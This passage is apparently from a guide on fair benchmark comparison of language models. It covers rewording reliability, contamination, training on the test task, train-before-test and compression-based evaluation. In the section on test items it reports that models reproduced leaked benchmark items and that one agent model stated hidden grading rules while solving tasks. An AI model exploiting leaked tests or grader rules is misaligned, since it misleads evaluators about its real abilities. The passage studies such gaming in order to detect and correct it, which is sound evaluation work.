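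Faghih and colleagues looked for this pattern in real models. They had a language model rewrite benchmark questions without changing their meaning, and kept questions with at least five valid wordings. A question's *accessibility* for a model, a, is the share of wordings the model answers correctly. The model's chance of answering at least one of k randomly chosen wordings correctly is 1 − (1 − a)^k, and its chance of answering all k correctly is a^k. Averaging each of these chances over the questions gives the two kinds of score in the example above.

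On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, four models had accuracies within 2.8 points of each other, but the share of questions they answered correctly in *every* tested wording differed by up to 11.1 points (interval 8.6 to 13.7). On a tool-use benchmark, GPT-5.4-Mini and the small Qwen-3 1.7B had nearly the same average accessibility, but GPT-5.4-Mini got all five wordings right 9.6 points more often and at least one right 6.8 points less often. GPT-5.4-Mini is therefore the better choice for software that acts on the first answer, while Qwen-3 1.7B might be better for someone who can check answers and try again.

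Faghih and colleagues found 118 pairs of models whose average accessibility differed by 2 points or less. In 53% of them, the better model depended on whether success was required once or all five times. That percentage overstates how often the choice matters, since many of the differences were tiny. Only 11 pairs had gaps above 2 points on both measures, and in eight of those both gaps were statistically significant.

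Accuracy is a good guide to reliability when two models' accuracies are far apart, but a weaker one when they are close. Across all the models on a benchmark, the rankings by accuracy and by reliability had a Kendall's tau of 0.83 to 0.93. Among 164 pairs with accuracies within 3 points of each other, the more accurate model was less reliable in 40, and significantly less reliable in 16 of those.

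Repeating an item with the same wording shows only part of how much the correctness of a model's answers varies. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, pairs of Qwen-3 8B's answers to the same item differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time when it was different. If two models are nearly tied and users will phrase requests in their own ways, it is better to replace some of the repeated runs with runs on reworded items. All the wordings of one item form a group, so their scores should be averaged before the paired comparison.

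## How training data matched to a benchmark biases the comparison

Two models' scores may not be comparable even when they answer the same items in the same setting, because one model may have been trained on similar questions. Suppose X and Y both have an ability of 0 and every item has a difficulty of 1, so each model would score 27% by the Rasch formula. If X's training included thousands of questions in the same format, and this makes every item one unit easier for it, X scores 50%. A paired comparison will then show X 23 points ahead, the same lead it would have if it were one unit more able.

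### Four kinds of exposure

| Exposure | What the training data contain | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | The benchmark's own questions, usually with answers | Violation, even if accidental |
| Near copies | The same problems in other words | Violation if deliberate, but often unintended |
| Practice in the format | Other questions with the same layout | Ordinary development |
| Selected data | Text chosen because it resembles the benchmark | Ordinary development |

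The first two practices are *contamination*. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call practices like the last two *training on the test task*, meaning any use, during training, of knowledge about the tasks in a later test. They don't consider it malpractice. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, which differs from answering exam questions, and developers have good reasons to close that gap.

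*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) makes a similar distinction in different terms. It uses "benchleaking" for training on a benchmark's own test items and "benchmaxxing" for optimising toward a benchmark without them, for example by writing similar questions or guessing what the grader rewards.

The line between legitimate training and copying the test is not always clear. Developers who write new exercises in the style of a benchmark are doing normal work, but using a program to paraphrase the test items is copying the test. Training can bias a comparison even when it breaks no rule, and some of the largest biases described below arise this way.

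### Test items in the training data

After a base model answers a question, it often keeps writing in the same format. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* uses this tendency to look for leaked test items. It gives four base models some solved examples and one test question, then checks whether they go on to write other test items that were not in the prompt. An item counts as leaked only if the full question, its options or context, and the reference answer all match.

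Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval's 164 programming problems along with their reference solutions, including one problem with its original spelling mistake. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1%. When every reproduced item was counted as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, and the model dropped from first place to last.

ERNIE's corrected score is best read as a lower limit. Its HumanEval score fell from 100% to 3.66%, but only six problems were left after the correction, and ERNIE solved all of them. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it correctly answered 91% of all questions and about 86% of those it had not reproduced. It may have trained on some of the questions it did not reproduce, since a model can learn from an item without reproducing it. ERNIE's first place is therefore poor evidence of superior ability, but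 the results don't show that it is the weakest of the four models.

Test questions can leak into training data by accident. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, 2026) found that at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark, appeared word for word in the training data of Olmo 3. The error came to light because Olmo 3's developers publish their training data, and they have since fixed it.

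For AI agents, a leak can involve the grading rules instead of the questions. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0 asks for a four-part harmonisation in the style of Bach without specifying how high or low each voice may go. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, when asked to list its instructions, gave all four vocal ranges from the hidden tests. When solving tasks normally, it appeared to state hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi K3. An automatic judge made these counts, so some cases may be good guesses.

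### Near copies

Filters that search for matching strings can catch word-for-word copies of test items, but they usually miss the same problem worded differently. Training on these reworded problems is called *soft contamination*. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training example as a near copy, or "semantic duplicate", if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. For example, one item in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, asks for a function that flattens a nested list. Olmo 3's training data include a function that does the same thing with different code.

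The researchers searched about 260 GB of this data, consisting of a 1% sample of the pretraining data and all the data from later stages. For each test item, they retrieved the most similar training examples and had a language model judge which were near copies. They found at least one near copy for every MBPP item and for 76% of the items in CodeForces, a set of competition programming problems. No single filter they tried removed more than 6.5% of the near copies.

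The MBPP figure is less alarming than it sounds, because flattening a list is such a common exercise that almost any large collection of code will include it, even one compiled without looking at the benchmark. But near copies can help a model on the benchmark however they got into its training data.

Spiesberger and colleagues split MuSR, a benchmark of multistep reasoning problems, into two halves of 125 items. They wrote near copies of the items in one half and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on them. Accuracy on the other half, which had no copies in the fine-tuning data, rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, just as much as on the half that was copied.

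In a second experiment with a smaller dose of near copies, the researchers replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with near copies, four for each item in the first half. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the second half than when trained without the copies. For Olmo 3, part of that gap arose because the model trained without copies fell from 57.4% to 51.0%.

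The dose matches the rate the researchers estimated for MBPP. They found no natural copies of MuSR in the data they searched, so the result indicates what could happen with a benchmark whose problems are as common as MBPP's. If X's developer had collected such data and Y's hadn't, X could lead by 10 points on items that neither model had seen, even in reworded form.

The effect varies between benchmarks. Near copies of ZebraLogic puzzles barely helped, and one heavily altered version lowered accuracy by more than 8 points.

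### Practice in the format

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues studied training on the test task in 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, released between 2021 and mid-2024. They used GSM8K and the multiple-choice exam MMLU, which covers many subjects and gives four options per question. They divided the models at November 2023, around when developers began to report practices that amount to preparing for benchmarks. For example, the Qwen models' pretraining data included instructions paired with answers, and the developers of Llama 3 chose their mix of training text partly by testing how different mixes affected benchmark scores.

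A fair comparison of newer and older models has to allow for compute, the number of arithmetic operations in training. The study estimates it as:

compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Llama 2 70B trained on 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which gives 8.4 × 10²³ operations. Llama 3 8B has about a ninth as many parameters but trained on 15 trillion tokens, which gives 7.2 × 10²³ operations. The two therefore count as nearly equal in training compute.

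The researchers then fitted this regression to the scores:

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log(compute) − c) + θ × N + error

Here r is the chance score. The value c marks the compute at which models start to do better than chance, and α is how quickly accuracy rises beyond that point. N is 1 for models from after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute.

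As released, the newer models led the older ones by 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data for each benchmark, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Older models improved far more than newer ones, some rising from chance by more than 10 points. The gap shrank to about half a point on both benchmarks and was no longer statistically significant.

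This result suggests that the newer models were ahead because they had already been trained on task data. To test that explanation, the researchers tried to recreate the gap with older models alone. They fine-tuned copies of these models on the task data and compared them with the originals. The copies led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models had. When the researchers then fine-tuned both groups on the same data, the gap fell to 0.6 points on each benchmark.

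Another experiment changed the format of the test. ARC Challenge (a set of school science questions, unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles) and HellaSwag normally use a *cloze* format. The model never sees a list of options, and its answer is the option to which it gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. The researchers rewrote both benchmarks in MMLU's format, which lists the options and asks the model to pick one. The gap between newer and older models at equal compute was:

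| | Cloze | Multiple choice | Multiple choice after identical fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 0.1 points | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 points | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |

The questions were the same, so the large gap in the middle column comes from the format. Switching MMLU to cloze format had the opposite effect, reducing the newer models' lead to an insignificant 0.8 points. Those models seem mainly to have been better at answering multiple-choice questions. If they had simply known more, or had memorised facts from the test, they should have kept much of their lead without the lettered options.

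Differences in how much models trained on data matched to the benchmark can also change how model families compare. Before identical fine-tuning, Qwen 1.5 looked clearly better than Llama 2 and Pythia, and every Pythia model scored at about chance. Afterward, none of the three families was superior at equal compute. A score near chance may therefore mean only that a model can't handle the format. Among the older models, MMLU scores began to rise above chance at about 10²² training operations, but after training on 64,000 examples they did so at about 6 × 10²⁰.

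### How far the study's conclusion reaches

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues checked whether the fine-tuning procedure happened to suit older models. On MMLU, they gave each newer model the best of five learning rates (the size of the adjustments during training) and left the older models' rates alone. The gap stayed at about half a point.

A harder objection is that fine-tuning may teach the subject as well as the format. This probably explains little on MMLU, because the practice questions came from other benchmarks and the cloze result also suggests that the effect comes from format. It is a serious possibility on GSM8K, because working through 600,000 mathematics problems could well teach an older model some mathematics. The cloze experiment can't settle the question there, since GSM8K has no answer options to remove. It is safer to conclude that newer models had more practice at school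 mathematics and may have learned some mathematics from it.

The conclusion also applies only at equal compute. The newer models could still be better in practice. For example, Llama 3 8B roughly matches Llama 2 70B and is much cheaper to run.

All of these models date from before 2025, and most of today's leading models have had far more training after pretraining, so the size of the gaps may be quite different now. Some later evidence comes from models that specialise in mathematical reasoning. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found that their average lead of 27 points over the base model nearly vanished once every model had similar preparation, although DeepSeek-R1-Distill kept an advantage.

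### Text selected to resemble a benchmark

A developer can also prepare a model for a benchmark without writing any questions, by choosing which web pages it reads. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) does this openly with a method called benchmark-targeted ranking, or BETR:

1. Turn each benchmark example, and each of 10 million sampled web documents, into a list of numbers (an *embedding*). Texts with similar content get similar lists.
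2. Have each benchmark example rank the sampled documents by similarity. A document's score is the best rank it gets from any example.
3. Train a small, fast classifier to recognise documents whose scores are in the top 10%.
4. Run the classifier on the full collection, which is too large to compare with every example, and keep the highest-scoring documents until they make up 10% of the text.

The main version uses more than 14,000 examples from the *training* sets of ten common benchmarks, so it needs no test items. Choosing documents by their similarity to test items instead barely changed average accuracy (62.4% against 62.3%). Removing documents that overlapped with the test sets also made almost no difference.

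The researchers trained over 500 models with different filters and amounts of compute. BETR reached the same average accuracy on the ten benchmarks with 2.1 times less compute than DCLM-Baseline, a strong existing filter, and 4.7 times less than with no filter. Two developers could therefore use the same model design and amount of compute and still get different scores because they kept different web pages.

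Aiming at a single benchmark shows how strongly the choice of text can shape a comparison. These two models have 7 billion parameters each and the same amount of training:

| Benchmark used to select the text | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 61.5% | 28.7% |
| MMLU | 50.8% | 53.0% |

The models' ranking reverses, by far more than luck would explain. The models have different strengths, but these come from the choice of training documents. The first model's 28.7% on MMLU is barely above chance.

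Targeting all ten benchmarks avoids most of this trade-off among them but lowers performance on other benchmarks. In a larger training run, the model trained on BETR text scored 66.5% on the ten benchmarks, and the model trained on DCLM-Baseline text scored 64.8%. On 39 other benchmarks, the BETR model scored 44.2% and the DCLM-Baseline model scored 46.3%. A reader who saw only the scores on the ten benchmarks would pick the model that does worse on the other 39.

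DCLM-Baseline isn't a neutral reference either, because its developers chose their examples of good text by testing how candidates affected benchmark results. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* argues that data selection generally works this way, and that BETR only makes the target explicit. If so, most models will have had some preparation, and it is useful when comparing two of them to ask how closely each one's data match the particular benchmark.

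### A small model trained on a benchmark's question families

One example is *this-that-model-1.0*, a paper from the company FLock.io. In it, Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) describe a model with 1.88 billion parameters that picks from a list of options without writing any text. They built a benchmark of 7,305 questions in 15 families, many of them about routes and distances in mazes. At first their model scored 40.9%, not far above the 34.3% it would get by always giving the same answer.

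They then generated 60,200 new questions from the same 15 families, checked that no test item was among them, and trained the model on them. Its score rose to 83.9%. On a subset of 2,250 questions it scored 84.4%, just ahead of the far larger Claude Sonnet 5 at 83.6%.

Claude was meeting these kinds of question for the first time, whereas the small model had practised all of them. Cheng and colleagues say so themselves and call the comparison a real fact about the product but a weak scientific one. The scoring rule matters as well. Claude gave no usable answer to 278 questions, which counted as wrong, and it answered about 95% of the rest correctly. (The unanswered questions may have been harder than average.)

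For a company that needs exactly these decisions, the small model may still be the better choice, because it runs on a laptop and answers in about 31 milliseconds. But its score is weak evidence of how well it would do other tasks. A second round of training, aimed at five families of tasks, improved its performance on those five and on none of the other 13.

### Skill or familiarity

Some people would say that none of this is a bias, because practice is how anyone acquires a skill. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare training on data matched to a benchmark with altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and it became normal. The researchers conclude that evaluators should accept such preparation and give it to every model.

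Spiesberger and colleagues consider a stronger version of this view, that perhaps developers should simply train models on every common task, which would make performance on unfamiliar tasks matter less. They accept the point but reply that developers who do this should say so, and that even thorough coverage of known tasks may not prepare a model for new ones.

Both sides can be right because they are making different claims. Training a model on tasks like those in the benchmark is useful to people whose own tasks are similar. But practice on multiple-choice questions does little for someone who asks open-ended ones, and a higher score from that practice isn't evidence that the model knows more history or medicine.

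Testing on new items of the same kind can't separate skill from familiarity with that kind of item. The small model had never seen its test mazes, and Olmo 3 improved on the half of MuSR without copies. A useful test has to change something familiarity depends on while still requiring the same skill. The cloze version of MMLU does this by changing the format.

Another approach is to ask for the same information in a different way. On 300 mazes, Cheng and colleagues asked their model which of five ranges the shortest route's length fell into, and whether that length was odd or even. The model had trained on the first question but not the second. When it chose the right range, it answered the odd-or-even question correctly 51.3% of the time, about as often as guessing would, so it clearly wasn't working out the exact length. It might still be able to estimate rough distance, just as a person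 can judge that a town is 20 to 30 km away without knowing whether the number is odd.

A related benchmark can serve as a control to test whether a model has gained skill or only familiarity with a benchmark. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on near copies of MBPP exercises, its accuracy rose by 7 points on the MBPP items without copies and by 12 on HumanEval, from 55.3% to 67.0%, which suggests real programming skill. After the MuSR training, accuracy on a set of detective stories stayed at about 28%. Guessing would score about 24%, so this control was probably too hard to reveal an improvement, and the result doesn't show that the model gained only familiarity. The researchers recommend choosing a control on which the model already scores well above chance.

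Scores on altered versions of familiar tasks are hard to interpret. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports results on 89 programming tasks before and after changes to their requirements or starting code. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from 75.8% to 62.5%. The paper suggests that the models may have overfitted to the original tasks, but the changes may also have made the tasks harder. Kimi leads on both versions, so these results give no sign that familiarity with the originals determined which model scored higher. A reversal would have been much stronger evidence that familiarity affected the scores, as would equal scores on both versions from a similar model that had not been exposed to the originals.

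The most direct test is to train Y on the kind of benchmark-like problems X was trained on. If a little of this training closes the gap, X's lead came mostly from familiarity with the format. If Y needs hundreds of thousands of worked problems to catch up, it may have had to learn the skill itself. A lead that remains after both models have had enough of this training, like DeepSeek-R1-Distill's, is better evidence that X has learned more than the format.

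## How to check and correct for unequal preparation

Training both models on the same practice problems requires access to their weights (the numbers that training adjusts), which few readers of a benchmark table have. With less access there are still useful checks:

| Access | What to do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Published scores | Rank models with known practice separately | Developers may not disclose what they trained on |
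| Ability to run the models | Test on new items, and on the same content in a new format | Practice may help on the new version too |
| Weights | Give every model the same training, then test | The result depends on the training data |

### With published scores only

Developers sometimes disclose that they trained a model on questions in a benchmark's style or on text from its field. A reader can mark those models and rank them separately. *FrontierMat* (2026), a benchmark on materials research, does this with a version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B adapted to that field. The adaptation raised the model's score from 36.7% to 55.4%, the highest of any model tested. The main ranking leaves the adapted model out and covers only five general-purpose models, led by GPT-6 Astra.

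The adapted model, like FLock.io's small model in the previous section, may be the best choice for its own field without being more capable in general. Comparing it with the original Qwen model is more informative than comparing it with Astra, because the two Qwen versions differ only in the adaptation, which raised the score on this benchmark by 18.7 points.

Developers often don't disclose their training data, so it isn't possible to mark which categories a model has trained on. Partly for this reason, *RECIPE* (2026), a paper on planning practical tasks with the help of instructional videos, puts two closed commercial models in a separate table. The closed models did better on three datasets that RECIPE had kept out of its own training than on the datasets it had trained on, while RECIPE's models did the reverse. The paper describes this as consistent with contamination but says outsiders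 can't verify it. The pattern is weak evidence because it could also appear without contamination. RECIPE's models would naturally do better on the datasets they had trained on, and a model that had trained on neither group would do better on the easier one.

### New items of the same kind

An evaluator who can run the models can write new items that resemble the public ones and calculate a gap for each model. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines it as:

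gap = score on the public items − score on matched new items

If a model scores lower on new items than on public ones, the new items may only be harder. If model X's score drops much more than model Y's, X has probably benefited more from exposure to the public items. As with categories, the clearest result is a reversal, where X leads on the public items and Y leads on the new ones.

*CoEval* (2026) produced a reversal on purpose by making a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, memorise 200 public science questions:

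| | Public items | New items |
|---|---|---|
| Small model before training | 62.5% | 53% |
| Small model after memorising the public items | 100% | 74% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.5% | 81% |

The small model beats GPT-4o-mini on the public items but loses to it on the new ones. However, its score on the new items also rose by 21 points, although it had never seen them. It may have learned some science from the 200 questions, or only how to answer questions of this kind.

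Writing new items that match the difficulty of the originals takes a lot of work. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes GSM1k, a human-written counterpart to GSM8K. The writers saw three GSM8K problems at a time and had to produce new ones with the same number of solution steps. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,205 remained after the checks and a final selection to match the size of GSM8K's answers.

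The researchers then tested in several ways whether the new problems matched GSM8K's. People shown four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems or 4.4 new ones. Two language models trained on data from before GSM8K's publication each scored about the same on both sets.

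Accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems. Several model families, including Phi and Mistral, showed a drop at almost every size, while the leading models of the time showed almost none. Even a model with a clear drop could have real skill. Phi-2 lost 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems.

A gap near zero doesn't show that two models had equal preparation, since practice on similar problems helps with both the original and the new items. New items also lose their value once they enter training data. The GSM1k team initially kept its problems private. It sent them to commercial models for testing, but held back a few extra ones in case those leaked.

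### Correcting for a difference in difficulty

If the new items aren't equally hard, other models can show what score to expect. Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, describe a method with four steps:

1. Choose a comparison set, such as new items of the same kind.
2. Run a group of reference models on both the original benchmark and the comparison set.
3. Fit a curve that gives the expected original score for each comparison score.
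4. Subtract the suspect model's expected score from its actual score on the original.

In one illustration, a model scores 60% on the comparison set and 72% on the original. The comparison set is much easier, and reference models that score 60% on it would be expected to score only 37% on the original. The model is therefore 35 points above expectation, although its two scores differ by only 12 points. Resampling the items and reference models many times gives an uncertainty interval for the 35-point figure.

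The choice of comparison set determines what the method can detect. Reworded items reveal memorised wording. New items of the same kind also reveal problems that the model memorised in substance. A different benchmark for the same task can reveal that a model practised the original's format, but a gap there could also come from a real difference in ability, since two benchmarks seldom require exactly the same skills. Dekoninck and colleagues call for interpreting such gaps more carefully.

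If the reference models also had practice, the method shows only how much more a model benefited than they did, which is still useful for comparing X with Y.

### The same content in a new form

Another check is to keep the content of each item and change its form. The cloze version of MMLU in the previous section did this by removing the list of options. Rewording the questions is easier but changes less. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini reword each of nearly 53,000 multiple-choice questions in five ways. The 34 models they tested scored lower on the reworded questions, but their ranking stayed fairly stable.

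This is only mildly reassuring about comparisons between models with similar scores. The models' average scores on the original wording ranged from 24% to 87%, and six were at about chance, so almost any change would have left much of the ranking the same. Rewording also can't detect training on near copies, because those are already reworded.

Rewriting a test can introduce a new bias. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the researchers fine-tuned a model on Greek text produced by a commercial model family, then used the same family to translate GSM8K into Greek. On the machine translations, one fine-tuned version beat the original model by 95.1% to 90.7%. On 250 items translated by people, the original led by 95.6% to 94.0%. That second lead is small enough to be chance, but the machine-translated items clearly put the original at a disadvantage. The fine-tuned model had been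 trained on that style of Greek but had never seen the test items, so a search for leaked questions would not have revealed the bias.

Giving a model only the first part of a question can reveal whether it has memorised the rest. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, and Llama 3.1 8B completed 3.8%. On a newer benchmark, LiveMathBench, neither model completed any problem exactly. These results strongly suggest that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorised many of the MATH-500 problems.

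### Training every model before the test

With the weights, an evaluator can equalise preparation instead of looking for signs that it was unequal. The ICLR 2025 study in the previous section used this adjustment to compare older and newer models, and it is now called *train-before-test*:

1. Find training items that resemble the benchmark's, and make sure that no test items are among them.
2. Set some of them aside as a validation set.
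3. Fine-tune every model on the remaining items with the same procedure.
4. Keep the version of each model that does best on the validation set.
5. Run the kept versions on the test items and compare them.

The aim is to give every model enough practice that earlier practice hardly matters. A model with no earlier practice should gain much more from this than one that has already had plenty.

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) applied the procedure to 61 models and 24 benchmarks, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models. They trained each model for five passes through the data at each of three learning rates. To save memory, they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged.

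They then measured how closely each pair of benchmarks agreed on the ranking of the models. With the models as released, the average Kendall's tau was 0.52, which means that about 24% of pairs of models were in opposite orders on two benchmarks. After equal training, tau rose to 0.76 and the share fell to 12%. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. NQ-Open, a set of factual questions without answer options, had been the biggest outlier. Its average agreement with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

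Benchmarks in the same category also came to agree more:

| Category | Benchmarks | Tau as released | Tau after equal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language understanding | 9 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Commonsense reasoning | 4 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Question answering | 5 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Physics, biology and chemistry | 2 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Mathematics | 2 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Medicine | 2 | 0.62 | 0.80 |

Each of the last three rows is based on a single pair of benchmarks. For example, the rise in mathematics shows only that GSM8K and the multiple-choice MathQA now rank the models more similarly.

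Agreement between different categories rose almost as high. After equal training, the commonsense benchmarks agreed slightly more with the question-answering benchmarks (0.81) than with each other (0.76). By the criteria given earlier, some of these categories are then of little use for predicting how models will rank. The result also suggests that many of the apparent strengths and weaknesses in a table of released models come from differences in preparation.

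### Whether more agreement means better measurement

Agreement alone doesn't prove that the new rankings are right. As with BIG-Bench Hard earlier, a wide range of model sizes raises it, and these models have between 70 million and 14 billion parameters. When Zhang and colleagues compared only models of similar size, agreement was much lower:

| Parameters | Tau as released | Tau after equal training |
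|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 1 to 2 billion | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 2 to 3 billion | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 6 to 7 billion | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 7 to 8 billion | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 billion | 0.15 | 0.43 |

Equal training helped in every group, but about 36% of pairs of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters still changed order from one benchmark to another. Someone choosing between two models of that size can't assume the winner on one benchmark will win on the next. Some of these reversals may be due to chance, because models of similar size tend to have close scores.

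Evidence from outside the benchmarks partly supports the new rankings. The researchers measured how well the models predicted text published in 2025, after all the models had come out. For base models, the ranking by this measure before fine-tuning agreed well with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning (average tau of 0.78), so fine-tuning didn't create the order. But larger models also predict text better, so size may explain most of the agreement.

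An evaluator who can't train the models can give each one a few solved examples in the prompt. Five examples raised the average tau from 0.52 to 0.61, so they provided some of the benefit of fine-tuning with very few resources.

### Equal training without a training set

Many benchmarks have no suitable training items, and the choice of substitute can matter a lot. Wang and Heckel fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four sources, and its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the source. Their alternative uses *reinforcement learning*, in which a model produces answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. It has two stages:

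1. The model repeatedly attempts a single labelled example, and correct answers earn a reward. This mainly teaches it the format.
2. The model attempts the benchmark's own questions without the answer key. It answers each question 32 times, and answers that match the most common one earn a reward.

If 20 of the 32 answers to a question are "7", the second stage rewards "7", whether or not it is right. This helps when a model gives the right answer more often than any single wrong one, and can do harm otherwise. On a medical benchmark, a small model that skipped the first stage ended up diagnosing appendicitis in 99.93% of cases.

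Training on the test questions, even without the answers, could raise a model's accuracy on those questions alone. Wang and Heckel checked for this by training on half of MATH-500 and testing on the other half. Accuracy was nearly the same on both halves, so the models had not just adapted to the questions they trained on. The method also made model rankings more consistent across benchmarks, as fine-tuning does. For example, the rank correlation between GSM8K and MathQA rose from 0.58 to 0.91. For one small model on GSM8K, the whole procedure took 6.6 times as long as direct evaluation, compared with 32 times for fine-tuning.

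Wang and Heckel used this method in the previous section's example, where the 27-point lead of specialised mathematical reasoning models nearly vanished. Those models were fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and after both stages this base model beat several of them. The exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from the written reasoning of a much stronger model.

The 27 points came from the original papers, whose settings may have differed, so unequal practice may not explain all of the drop. Memorisation is a more serious complication, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete more than half of the MATH-500 problems from their openings, and the fine-tuned versions started from the same weights. Similar scores could partly reflect answers that all of these models had memorised. Wu and colleagues found that even random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, but only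 correct rewards steadily improved its score on newly generated arithmetic problems.

The gaps were also small on average across four benchmarks, including recent contest problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B showed less sign of having memorised. Much of the 27-point lead therefore probably came from familiarity, but repeating the comparison on new problems would better test whether the models reason equally well.

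### When equal training answers the wrong question

Train-before-test measures a model's *potential*, or how well it can do after training, but most people use models as released. If X beats Y as released but loses after both have had the same training, X is the better choice for someone who will use it unchanged on tasks like those in the benchmark, while Y is better for someone who plans to fine-tune. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results both as released and after training.

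The 16-point spread between training sources also weakens any claim about a single model's potential. Giving X and Y the same data makes the comparison fairer, but the data may still suit one of them better. A simple check is to repeat the comparison with a second training set. If X leads both times, the choice of data probably didn't decide the result. The reinforcement-learning method avoids this choice, but it relies on a majority vote, which is little use for tasks such as writing code, where two correct answers can look completely different.

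It is also unclear how far the ranking study applies to today's strongest models. Its largest models have 14 billion parameters, and most of its benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, where a little practice with the format can make a large difference. Frontier models have usually had a lot of this practice already, so equal training might change their order less. Practice could matter more on long tasks for AI agents, but the study provides no evidence either way.

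The companies behind many leading models don't release the weights, and some don't easily allow fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues reply that this is a problem with the providers, not the method. They may be right, but for someone who has to compare closed models now, the practical options are new items, a changed format and a few solved examples in the prompt.

### Predicting newly published text

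Evaluators can test base models on new data without writing any questions. *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) measures how well models predict recently published text. Every base model has trained on predicting text, so none is disadvantaged by an unfamiliar format.

A model that predicts a text well can also compress it well. If it gave the next piece of text a probability of 1/2, storing that piece takes 1 bit, and if it gave it 1/8, storing it takes 3 bits. The score is the compressed size as a percentage of the original:

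compression rate = 100 × bits needed / (8 × bytes in the original text)

Lower is better. The July 2026 edition covers 80 models and 14 kinds of text, with 500 samples of each. Some results for two of the best models are:

| | News | English fiction | Mathematics papers | Python code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 7.46% | 9.17% | 5.98% | 4.15% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base | 8.25% | 9.73% | 5.78% | 4.24% |

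Both models compress Python to less than half the rate of fiction, but code is more repetitive, so this doesn't show that they are better at programming than at literature. Comparing the two models within each category is more informative. Gemma leads on news and Qwen on mathematics papers, which suggests that they have different strengths.

Those strengths may still reflect how much of each kind of text the developers included in pretraining.

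Tan and colleagues can't guarantee that models haven't seen the benchmark's text, because copies may have circulated earlier and developers don't always disclose their training data's cutoff dates. They also have to replace the text regularly, since later models may train on it. The method is only for base models, because compression doesn't capture abilities that a model gains from later training, such as following instructions.

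Compression is also only an indirect guide to performance on tasks. Across the 80 models, those that compressed scientific papers and code better tended to score higher on MMLU, with a rank correlation of −0.88 (negative because a lower compression rate is better). But a curve based on model size alone explains 91.5% of the variation in compression across all the text, and larger models generally score higher on MMLU too. So the correlation is much weaker evidence about which of two similarly sized models will do better on a task.

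## What happens when category scores are averaged into one number

Leaderboards usually rank models by one overall number, most often the average of their category scores. An average makes a point in one category worth a fixed amount in another, even if nobody intends that comparison. Percentages from different categories don't share a unit, so someone has to choose how much a point in each category counts, and that choice can determine which model ranks first.

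### Three averages of one table

Suppose that three models have these scores (X and Y start afresh here):

| | Category A | Category B | Category C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 90 | 40 | 60 |
| Model Y | 92 | 42 | 45 |
| Model Z | 85 | 30 | 40 |

The *raw mean* is the sum of a model's scores divided by the number of categories.

*Min-max* rescaling first sets the worst model in each category to 0 and the best to 1, and then takes the mean:

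rescaled score = (score − worst score) / (best score − worst score)

In C, where the scores run from 40 to 60, Y's 45 becomes 5/20, or 0.25.

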